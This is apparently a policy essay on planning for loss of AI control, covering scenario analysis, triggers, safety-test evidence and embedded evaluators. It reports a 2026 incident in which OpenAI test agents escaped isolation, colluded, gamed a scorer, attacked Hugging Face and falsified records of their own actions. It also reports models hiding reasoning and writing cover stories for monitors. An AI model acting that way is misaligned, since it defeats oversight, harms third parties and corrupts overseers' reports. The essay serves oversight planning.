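The middle policy loses to halting in nine of the 25 futures. In eight of those nine, control has at least a 30% chance of failing and stopping works no more than 70% of the time. Only one other future meets both conditions. "Control is fragile and stopping is unreliable" is therefore a good short description of where the policy fails, and a planner could write it up as a scenario for officials to discuss.

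In a real study with dozens of unknowns, an algorithm searches for such descriptions. Analysts judge each description by how many of the failures it covers and how few successes it includes. A broader description covers more failures but also more successes, so analysts have to balance the two criteria.

The table also suggests how to improve the policy. The government could require companies to demonstrate that their emergency stops work at least 80% of the time, and it could halt development if they can't. At that level of reliability, the middle policy beats halting unless the chance of failure is above 46%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 40% could therefore both accept the rule.

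### Using the approach without a model

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this thinking to the safety policies of leading AI companies, without running a model. Under these policies, a company must add safeguards to a system that reaches a given level of capability, or hold it back. Mengesha criticises the policies for concentrating on prevention and barely covering how different organisations would work together if prevention failed. For example, they include no clear response to a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but can't improve itself, a situation in which people would be unsure how dangerous the model was.

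Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans, which might reveal problems that are hard to see in any one of them. For example, an AI company might expect its cloud provider to disconnect an escaped system, while the provider planned to wait for a government order and the government planned to wait for the company's report.

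This is a good way round the dispute over odds, because two companies that disagree about whether the chance of an escape is 1% or 30% can still tell each other how they would respond to one. Such disclosure may also make them more willing to take precautions. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players could contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When players did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, partly because nobody could be sure that the others would contribute.

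Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for readiness. To discourage this, the authority could hold regular exercises and make companies post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Companies with better plans might get easier access to government contracts.

The argument also shows less than a full robust decision making study would, because Mengesha picked the neglected scenarios by judgement. They illustrate gaps in the policies but don't show which gaps matter most. Once organisations had filed their plans, analysts could test those plans against thousands of combinations of delays, refusals and technical failures. They might find, for instance, that a slow government order did little harm unless the escaped system could also copy itself within an hour.

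### What the models cannot supply

A model of AI control needs equations for how control fails, and nobody has reliable ones. Uuk and colleagues did not combine their eight properties into one estimate of the risk because no validated model specifies how the properties work together. Analysts can run several rival models to see whether a policy does well in all of them, but they will still miss anything that every modeller has overlooked. Kahn and Mann's compromise, for example, did not account for the enemy developing a new missile.

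Running more futures does not produce odds either. The middle policy loses in nine of the 25 futures in the table, or 36%, but that share depends on which futures the table includes. Adding a row in which stopping works 95% of the time would lower the share to 30% without changing the actual risk.

A model also cannot determine how bad each outcome is. Saeri and colleagues faced this problem when they put many kinds of harm on one scale. Their top level included both a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule, though they acknowledge that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. CIGI suggests that technical experts estimate the benefits and risks of an AI system, and that a political process involving citizens decide what level of risk is acceptable. That division is sensible, but it works only if officials can see the score given to each outcome. If they see only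 the final ranking of policies, the modellers have in effect made the political choice for them.

The reliability of an emergency stop is especially hard to model because an AI system might behave differently in a drill. A company could measure an 80% success rate on systems that don't resist and still not know the rate for one that does, so it should also test its plan with a much lower rate. If the emergency stop works only half the time, the chance of losing control must be below about 23% for the middle policy to beat halting.

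## Signs that show which scenario is unfolding

A government can choose a policy without a final estimate of the odds of losing control. In the invented example with three policies, accelerating AI was best if the chance of failure was below 5.6%, proceeding with a tested means of stopping was best between 5.6% and 46%, and halting was best above 46%. Officials who put the chance at 20% can start with the middle policy and decide now what evidence would make them switch.

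### Plans that change course

People who plan for floods and climate change face a similar problem, because they have to build before they know how far the sea will rise. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, propose that planners set out a long-term vision, commit to some actions now and create a framework to guide later ones. A coastal town, for example, might raise its sea wall by half a metre this year and keep the land behind it empty in case the town needs a bigger wall later. It would then count how often the sea came over the wall, and start building the bigger one if that happened three times in five years.

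The number of floods is a signpost, and three in five years is a *trigger*, the value at which the planners take the next step. If the town sets the trigger too low, it may pay for a wall it doesn't need, and if it sets the trigger too high, the wall may come after the worst flood. *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, by Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, examines whether a plan can adapt on time, which depends partly on the choice of trigger.

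Agreeing on the trigger in advance also makes it harder to keep postponing action to collect another year of data. That matters for AI because no team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns.

AI companies already use something like triggers. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said Astra had reached the critical threshold, and it at first let only trusted testers use the strongest of these abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI was sensible to act on doubt instead of waiting for proof. But this threshold measures what a model can do, so even a perfectly obedient model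 could reach it.

### What a clean test is worth

An AI system with hidden goals, unlike a rising sea, has a reason to hide the warning signs by behaving well when people are watching. In the British Take-Off scenario, incidents therefore look isolated and repairs seem to work, much as they would if the system were under control.

Passing a safety test is weak evidence that control is holding if an AI system would probably pass even when control is failing. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that control is failing. Suppose also that a leading AI system passes the test 95% of the time when control holds and 80% of the time when it doesn't. Out of 100 possible worlds, control holds in 80, and the system passes in 76 of them. Control is failing in the other 20, and the system passes in 16 of them. Control is therefore failing in 16 of the 92 worlds where the system passes, or about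 17%, so a pass barely changes the officials' original estimate.

Suppose control is working in 80 of 100 possible worlds and failing in the other 20. If a serious incident happens in 5% of the worlds where control is working and 30% of those where it is failing, that makes 4 worlds and 6 worlds. Seeing an incident therefore raises the chance that control is failing from 20% to 60%.

| What officials see | How often if control holds | How often if control is failing | New chance that control is failing |
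|---|---|---|---|
| A clean safety test | 95% | 80% | 17% |
| A failed safety test | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| No serious incident | 95% | 70% | 16% |
| A serious incident | 5% | 30% | 60% |

The safety test is still worth running, because a failure would raise the estimate to 50%, enough to switch from the middle policy to a halt. A clean result would leave the policy unchanged. It would take nine clean tests in a row to bring the estimate below 5.6% and justify accelerating, assuming the tests were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a system that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next.

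Planners should choose signposts by comparing how often each would appear in the two kinds of world. A sign that is equally common in both doesn't help distinguish them, however alarming it looks. Improving a test also makes more sense than repeating it. If an out-of-control system passed only 40% of the time, a single pass would lower the estimated probability that the system is out of control from 20% to just under 10%.

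### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important evidence of 2026 came from a July test in which OpenAI measured how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune (2026).

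Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents worked together to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most of those already on their shared message board joined in anyway.

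Someone who started with a 20% estimate that control is failing would raise it to 60% if, as in the table, such an attack is six times as likely when control is failing (30% versus 5%). But this was a hacking test with some impossible tasks, and OpenAI described the main model as highly persistent, so a similar attack might well happen in a world where people mostly keep control. If it would happen in 20% of those worlds instead of 5%, the estimate rises only to 27%. In the example with three policies, an estimate of 60% would mean a halt, and 27% would mean carrying on with a tested means of stopping.

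The break-in also fits several of the British scenarios. Rogue systems cause outages in Open Frontier, and dangerous incidents push developers to make AI safer in Augmented Growth. OpenAI says it deactivated the main model afterwards, so people had not permanently lost control under the definition used so far, but they had failed to notice that they needed to intervene.

To tell the scenarios apart, a planner would want to know where the behaviour came from, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI left all three questions out of the investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. Whether the behaviour returns after a repair would be a better sign than the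 first incident, because a repair is more likely to only hide the problem when control is failing.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they were targeting the scorer. That is some evidence against a Take-Off in progress. However, the falsifications they found were small and obvious, and the team could not rule out larger ones that were harder to spot.

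This finding makes other signposts less reliable, because evaluators depend on the same kind of records. If officials now believe that an out-of-control system would pass a safety test 90% of the time instead of 80%, a pass lowers their estimate of the chance that the system is out of control from 20% to only 19%.

A planner could ask for the number of serious incidents per million hours of agent work, under the same level of monitoring, instead of acting when the total number of incidents gets too high. California's attorney general cited a total in November when he sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The total rises when companies run more agents or look harder for misbehaviour. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to control. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,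 both paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments in the summer, as Fortune reported. Fewer incidents during the pause wouldn't show that the models had become safer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the past, outside evaluators tested many models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside the company can instead study models during training and internal use.

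Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access in October 2026. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

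OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on narrower terms. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

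Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The last question determines how much weight the other answers deserve, because finding no sign of subversion is only slightly reassuring if evaluators can't detect such reasoning.

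Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The results could show officials whether a system that conceals bad behavior would pass, say, 80% of the tests or 40%, which they need to know before they can interpret a clean result. The results won't directly show whether control is failing.

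Evaluators' access is also a sign of which scenario is unfolding. Under terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A refusal is weak evidence that control is failing, because it might only protect a trade secret, but it is a good reason to put less weight on the rest of Apollo's report.

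A series of reports would be more useful than one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR repeated the assessment twice a year with the same questions and similar access, officials could see whether the findings were getting worse.

### Warnings from staff

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described internal debates at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

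Worry among employees is a weak sign by itself, because careful staff would worry whether or not control was failing. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described an earlier round of warnings in February. The phrase "unsafe to release" is also ambiguous, because a model that helps anyone break into a bank is unsafe to release even if it always obeys.

Some of the details are more informative. Mills's sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In either scenario, a model might show less of its reasoning because it no longer needs to write out each step. A false account written to satisfy a monitor is harder to explain if control is holding. The sources are anonymous and readers can't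 tell how many saw this behaviour, but embedded evaluators could check their claims.

Employees at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did this, outsiders would lose the evidence they now get from using the models. A government that watched only public products might see fewer problems just as the most capable systems became harder to control.

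### Signs that come in time

A trigger is useful only if people still have time to notice the sign, decide what to do and do it. The Hugging Face attack left very little time. The agents found a way in early on 11 July, hundreds had joined by that afternoon, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Early coverage said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but the independent findings about their motives did not come out until 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. Waiting to learn the motives before responding would have been far too slow.

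OpenAI has since said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May, two months before the attack. Although less certain than the break-in, that would have been an earlier warning that people could have acted on.

Even the serious incident in the invented example would be a false alarm four times in ten, so the first responses should be cheap to reverse. A health department that uses AI agents might agree on these triggers:

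| Signpost | Trigger | Response | Time the response takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break rules during training | The behaviour returns in a later model after the developer has repaired it | Give agents no new tasks until outsiders have investigated | Days |
| Evaluators' ability to detect hidden reasoning | Evaluators report that they can no longer do it reliably | Take agents out of payment systems and hospital equipment | Months |
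| Obedience to shutdown orders | One confirmed case of resistance | Disconnect every agent and start the emergency plan | Hours |

Resistance to a shutdown is the clearest sign in the table, but it may come too late. A system with hidden goals would have a reason to obey until it could resist successfully. The department would then need staff who could do the agents' work, so it has to keep them trained even before any trigger is met.

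The department can't observe any of these signs itself. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, a paper on climate planning, raises the question of who should monitor what, when and for whom. A British department's answer would need to include an agreement that developers or evaluators will tell the government about a sign within days, without waiting for a published report.

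For some measures, such as developing the technology to check compliance with an international limit on AI training, no sign is likely to come early enough, so governments have to start funding them without waiting for one.

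## How scenario exercises mislead, and whether they improve decisions

A government that pays for inspection technology before any warning sign appears is acting on a scenario, so it should want to know whether scenario exercises improve people's judgement. Researchers can't find out just by counting successes, because a good decision can turn out badly by chance. Most have tested something narrower, such as whether scenarios change what people recommend and how sure they are. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students as subjects.

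### Experiments on confidence

Supporters of scenario planning often present it as a cure for overconfidence. When people give a range they are 90% sure contains some future figure, such as a stock price, the range is likely to contain the real figure only 50–60% of the time, according to *Unpacking the Future*.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported that scenarios made his MBA students less overconfident. The students estimated figures that mattered to a business issue they had chosen, such as a profit margin, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. He suggested that scenarios reduce overconfidence by exploiting another error. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of the events in it, which is impossible, and this makes a neglected outcome feel real enough to take seriously. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might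 have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question twice.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and got the opposite result. Psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate decades ahead, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their topics.

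In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning made them less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented differently. It also improved their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated the quality of those decisions themselves.

Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead, at three one-day workshops for American transport agencies. The experts, who included company owners, freight executives and government planners, judged real investments in ports, railways and roads over the next 30 years. In the first two workshops, each expert made recommendations before seeing any scenario, after spending a morning on one, and after hearing about all of them.

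Using several scenarios barely changed the experts' overall confidence. At the second workshop, held at a port, they changed about 70% of their 285 judgements, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

More worryingly, the scenario that experts studied in the morning session influenced their advice about the real future, even though Phadnis and colleagues had assigned it at random after sorting the experts by type of employer. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, their new judgement was more favourable 63% of the time. For investments that the group had found wasteful, it was less favourable 69% of the time. Similarly, an official who spends a morning in the British Take-Off scenario may come out wanting emergency powers, while a colleague who spent it in Augmented Growth may not. Organisers can reduce this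 effect by having everyone work through both a controlled and an uncontrolled scenario before making recommendations.

Experts who were certain of a judgement at the start changed it only 37% of the time, so an exercise on AI control will probably influence undecided officials more than people with firm views.

At the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing, from building specific projects to setting money aside. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. That is encouraging for anyone who wants policies that can change with the evidence, but flexibility can also delay action, and some AI control measures take years to prepare.

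These results are weaker than the number of judgements suggests. There was no control group, and the statistical tests treated each judgement as independent even though one person might have made more than a dozen.

### Why more stories can make forecasts worse

A more serious problem is that imagining scenarios can inflate experts' probability estimates, as the political psychologist Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to a summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert gave the possible outcomes for Canada a total of 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. Open-minded specialists, who are normally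 the better forecasters, were affected most. Dogmatic experts did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

Tetlock's result is compatible with Schoemaker's, because in both cases imagining an outcome probably made it seem more likely. This effect helps people who have considered too few possibilities and harms people whose estimates were already sensible. A finance ministry that has never considered losing control of AI could benefit from a vivid scenario, while people who have discussed AI takeovers for years might become more certain without learning anything new.

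Training can improve forecasts. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The training took about 45 minutes, and the scenario version warned against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Forecasters with scenario training were slightly more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training were slightly more accurate still. Among people who worked alone, the average error in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

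Planners working on AI control can borrow the warning about totals, but the probability training taught people to start from a base rate, and these planners don't have one. The tournament's questions also closed after about three months on average, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes much sooner than people planning for 2035 can.

### A vivid story taken as probable

Readers make this mistake when they quote a date from a scenario as if it were a forecast, and writers can make it too. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, asked 40 Turkish students what might happen if Turkey stopped admitting Syrian refugees. Nobody asked for forecasts, but some students put as many as 17 into their first scenario. Turkey made that decision a few weeks later, so Wicke and colleagues could check the forecasts. On average, 45% of a student's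 forecasts came true within six months.

The AI Futures Project concedes that writing a detailed scenario can lead writers to overestimate its likelihood, because they can picture it more easily than futures they haven't written. They may also become more confident while still confused about parts they have glossed over. Probabilities are awkward to include within a story, so writers should note beside the text which events they think are likely and which they chose for convenience.

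This fault could change a policy. Suppose officials put the chance of losing control at 20%. They then hear about four ways it could happen: an AI system has hidden goals, thieves steal a model, people delegate too much, or a chain of accidents spreads among AI agents. Each sounds convincing, so they give each a 12% chance of being how control is lost, for a total of 48%. In the earlier example with three policies, that would be enough for them to halt AI development, although they have no new evidence.

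To correct this, the facilitator should ask for an equally detailed list of ways in which control could hold. If the officials' estimates for those add up to 95%, the overall total is 143%. Scaling everything back to 100% reduces the chance of losing control to 34% (48 ÷ 143), and the officials would proceed with a tested means of stopping AI instead of halting it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* supports this kind of correction, reporting that making analysts' probabilities consistent and then combining them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. But scaling can't fix an exercise that has six detailed stories of failure and one vague story of success.

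Planners can also combine scenario planning with crowdsourced forecasts, as Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman propose in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A crowd could forecast the early events in a scenario, such as whether AI agents from a second company will attack an outside system by next June. This would test the start of the scenario without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a permanent loss of control.

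Planners can make the opposite mistake and leave out extreme futures. The Government Office for Science defined each of its axes by two "plausible but extreme" outcomes. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such wording by asking people for extreme outcomes on subjects such as deaths from coronavirus in the UK. People asked for "plausible" values gave much the same answers as those asked for "probable" values, but people asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme ones. A planner who wants more extreme outcomes on the control axis could therefore ask the group what would surprise them. The answers won't necessarily be more accurate, so they are better for choosing what to test than for judging what is likely.

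### Two endings with nothing between them

When a scenario has only two endings, one in which people keep control and one in which AI kills everyone, a useful policy can seem worthless in both. For example, a hospital might keep enough staff to treat patients without AI. The extra staff seem a waste of money if AI always obeys, and they make no difference if everyone dies. But they would save many lives if engineers had to switch off every AI agent for a month before recovering control. Adding such an ending would show the policy's value.

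Each ending can also change how people judge the other. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people forecast demand for products or the level of a stock market index under a best-case or worst-case scenario. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts. Wicke and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second scenario instead pulled forecasts too far in its own direction. Planners therefore can't assume that a hopeful ending and a frightening one will balance each other. They could show some participants only one ending and check whether those participants judge the policy differently from those who see both.

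### Assumptions chosen for the sponsor or the cause

An organisation that pays for an exercise may prefer assumptions about control that suit it. If a company that sells AI agents sponsors scenarios about hospitals, for example, the designers might vary how quickly hospitals adopt the agents but never whether the agents obey. One warning sign is that the sponsor's main policy succeeds in every scenario. Another is that criminals and foreign rivals, rather than the sponsor's own systems, cause all the harm.

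Someone independent of the sponsor should choose the control assumption, preferably before seeing the policies. They can also use the method behind Shell's "three-miracles" scenario and list what has to happen for control to hold until 2035. For example, evaluators might have to learn to detect hidden goals, every leading developer might have to use their methods, and a company that was losing customers might have to delay a release because of a bad test result. If that seems a lot to expect, the set of scenarios needs one in which one of these things does not happen.

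Campaigners have the opposite temptation, to choose a frightening assumption because it will persuade people. A reader should be suspicious if every future without the writer's policy ends in disaster, or if officials are competent only when they adopt it. A scenario chosen to persuade can still be right, but the set should include a future in which the recommended policy is a serious mistake. The AI Futures Project suggests testing scenarios with "what if" questions, such as what happens if alignment is much harder than expected. Planners should also ask what happens if it is much easier.

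### Race stories that encourage racing

A scenario about a dangerous race can make the race more likely. Suppose two countries are developing AI, and each would score 90 if both were careful. A country that races scores 50 whatever its rival does, while a careful country whose rival races scores 10. Being careful is then the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a scenario lowers a president's estimate of that likelihood from 60% to 40%, racing becomes the better choice. The rival's leaders can read the same scenario and reach the same conclusion.

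The experiments described above did not test this effect, and a race story may instead persuade leaders to negotiate. Still, the risk is serious enough to justify a few precautions. The writer should give and date the evidence for how close the rival is, because an old estimate may make the race look closer than it is. The set of scenarios should also include one in which the rival is slower than feared and another in which it would accept a deal. A version written from the rival's side would help readers see how their own country's precautions might look like preparations to win.

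### The case against planning around superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they reject the idea that governments should plan around superintelligence. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. The last is slow, especially where mistakes can be fatal, so they expect AI's effects to spread over decades. They also think people can limit the power of a capable system with audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes.

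If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do harm. For example, allowing only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security. They would rather make society resilient through measures such as strengthening cyber defences, hiring more technical experts in government and funding research that reduces uncertainty. They also distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk because there is no base rate to derive them from.

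A strong criticism of scenario exercises that divide futures by whether people keep control is that, once a set includes an uncontrolled superintelligence, almost any sacrifice to prevent it can seem justified. Officials may then spend the exercise discussing missile strikes on data centres and never ask whether a hospital could manage without its software.

The main reply is that resilience depends on being able to recover, and nobody can recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Governments therefore need to plan to prevent those outcomes even if they are unlikely. As with CIGI's 5% example, this argument justifies planning more easily than drastic action. A fair test also has to include the danger that restrictions may be hard to reverse. If licensing left two companies in charge of all advanced AI, they might become powerful enough to stop a later government from changing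 the rules.

AI progress since the essay appeared has weakened some of its arguments more than others. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mainly about how fast organisations change. But AI companies can use a new system internally without waiting for regulators or cautious customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so slow adoption by the rest of the economy did not protect Hugging Face.

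The attack also gives reason to rely less on ordinary safeguards, since OpenAI's safeguards failed to keep the agents isolated. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better monitoring might have caught this and that Hugging Face stopped the attack within days. The incident therefore supports their case for resilience but weakens the assumption that companies will contain their systems competently.

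Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will be slow and uneven has held up better. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, but asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it run a power grid. The Government Office for Science expects that barriers will slow adoption in all of its scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of extinction estimates still seems justified, given how much the surveys disagree.

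The advice to leave superintelligence out of planning now looks much weaker. AI capabilities are rising so fast that a department whose policy has to last until 2035 can't safely assume AI will stay below the level of the best human experts. The department could still follow most of the essay's advice by spending most of its money on resilience and keeping a small team to plan for prevention. Much of that spending would go on measures that Narayanan and Kapoor have since endorsed jointly with the *AI 2027* team.

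### Whether governments decide differently

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This suggests that officials find them useful, but it doesn't show that any department made a different decision because of them, and the office gives no examples of policies that changed.

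The popularity of scenario planning is not good evidence that it works. Phadnis and colleagues note that 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it by 1981, yet in 2004 Schoemaker, one of its best-known advocates, still called the evidence of its usefulness anecdotal. A 2001 study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more money to spend on planning. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning, including its influence on decisions, and concluded that the subject needed more research and a broader evidence base.

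Even a good scenario may have no effect if the people in charge don't take part. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, say that Shell ignored its early scenarios because the small group of planners in London who produced them had not involved enough senior leaders. Later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted, but they had far more influence once those leaders took ownership of them. In exercises on AI control, however, leaders who help write the scenarios may choose comfortable assumptions. A sensible compromise is to let ministers choose the policy questions and join the discussions, but have outsiders decide how control might fail.

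The clearest reported change was among people who wrote a scenario themselves. Drafting Plan A led the AI Futures Project to make inspection technology a priority. The evidence is thinner for governments. The British health department used interviews to improve its scenarios, but a change in its health policy would be much better evidence that the exercise had worked.

A government could test whether scenario workshops improve decisions. Each policy team would first write down what it intended to do and why. Half the teams, chosen at random, would then hold a scenario workshop, while the others spent the same time on an ordinary review. Assessors who didn't know which teams had used scenarios would compare the revised policies. A year later, they would check whether budgets, legal powers or deadlines had changed.
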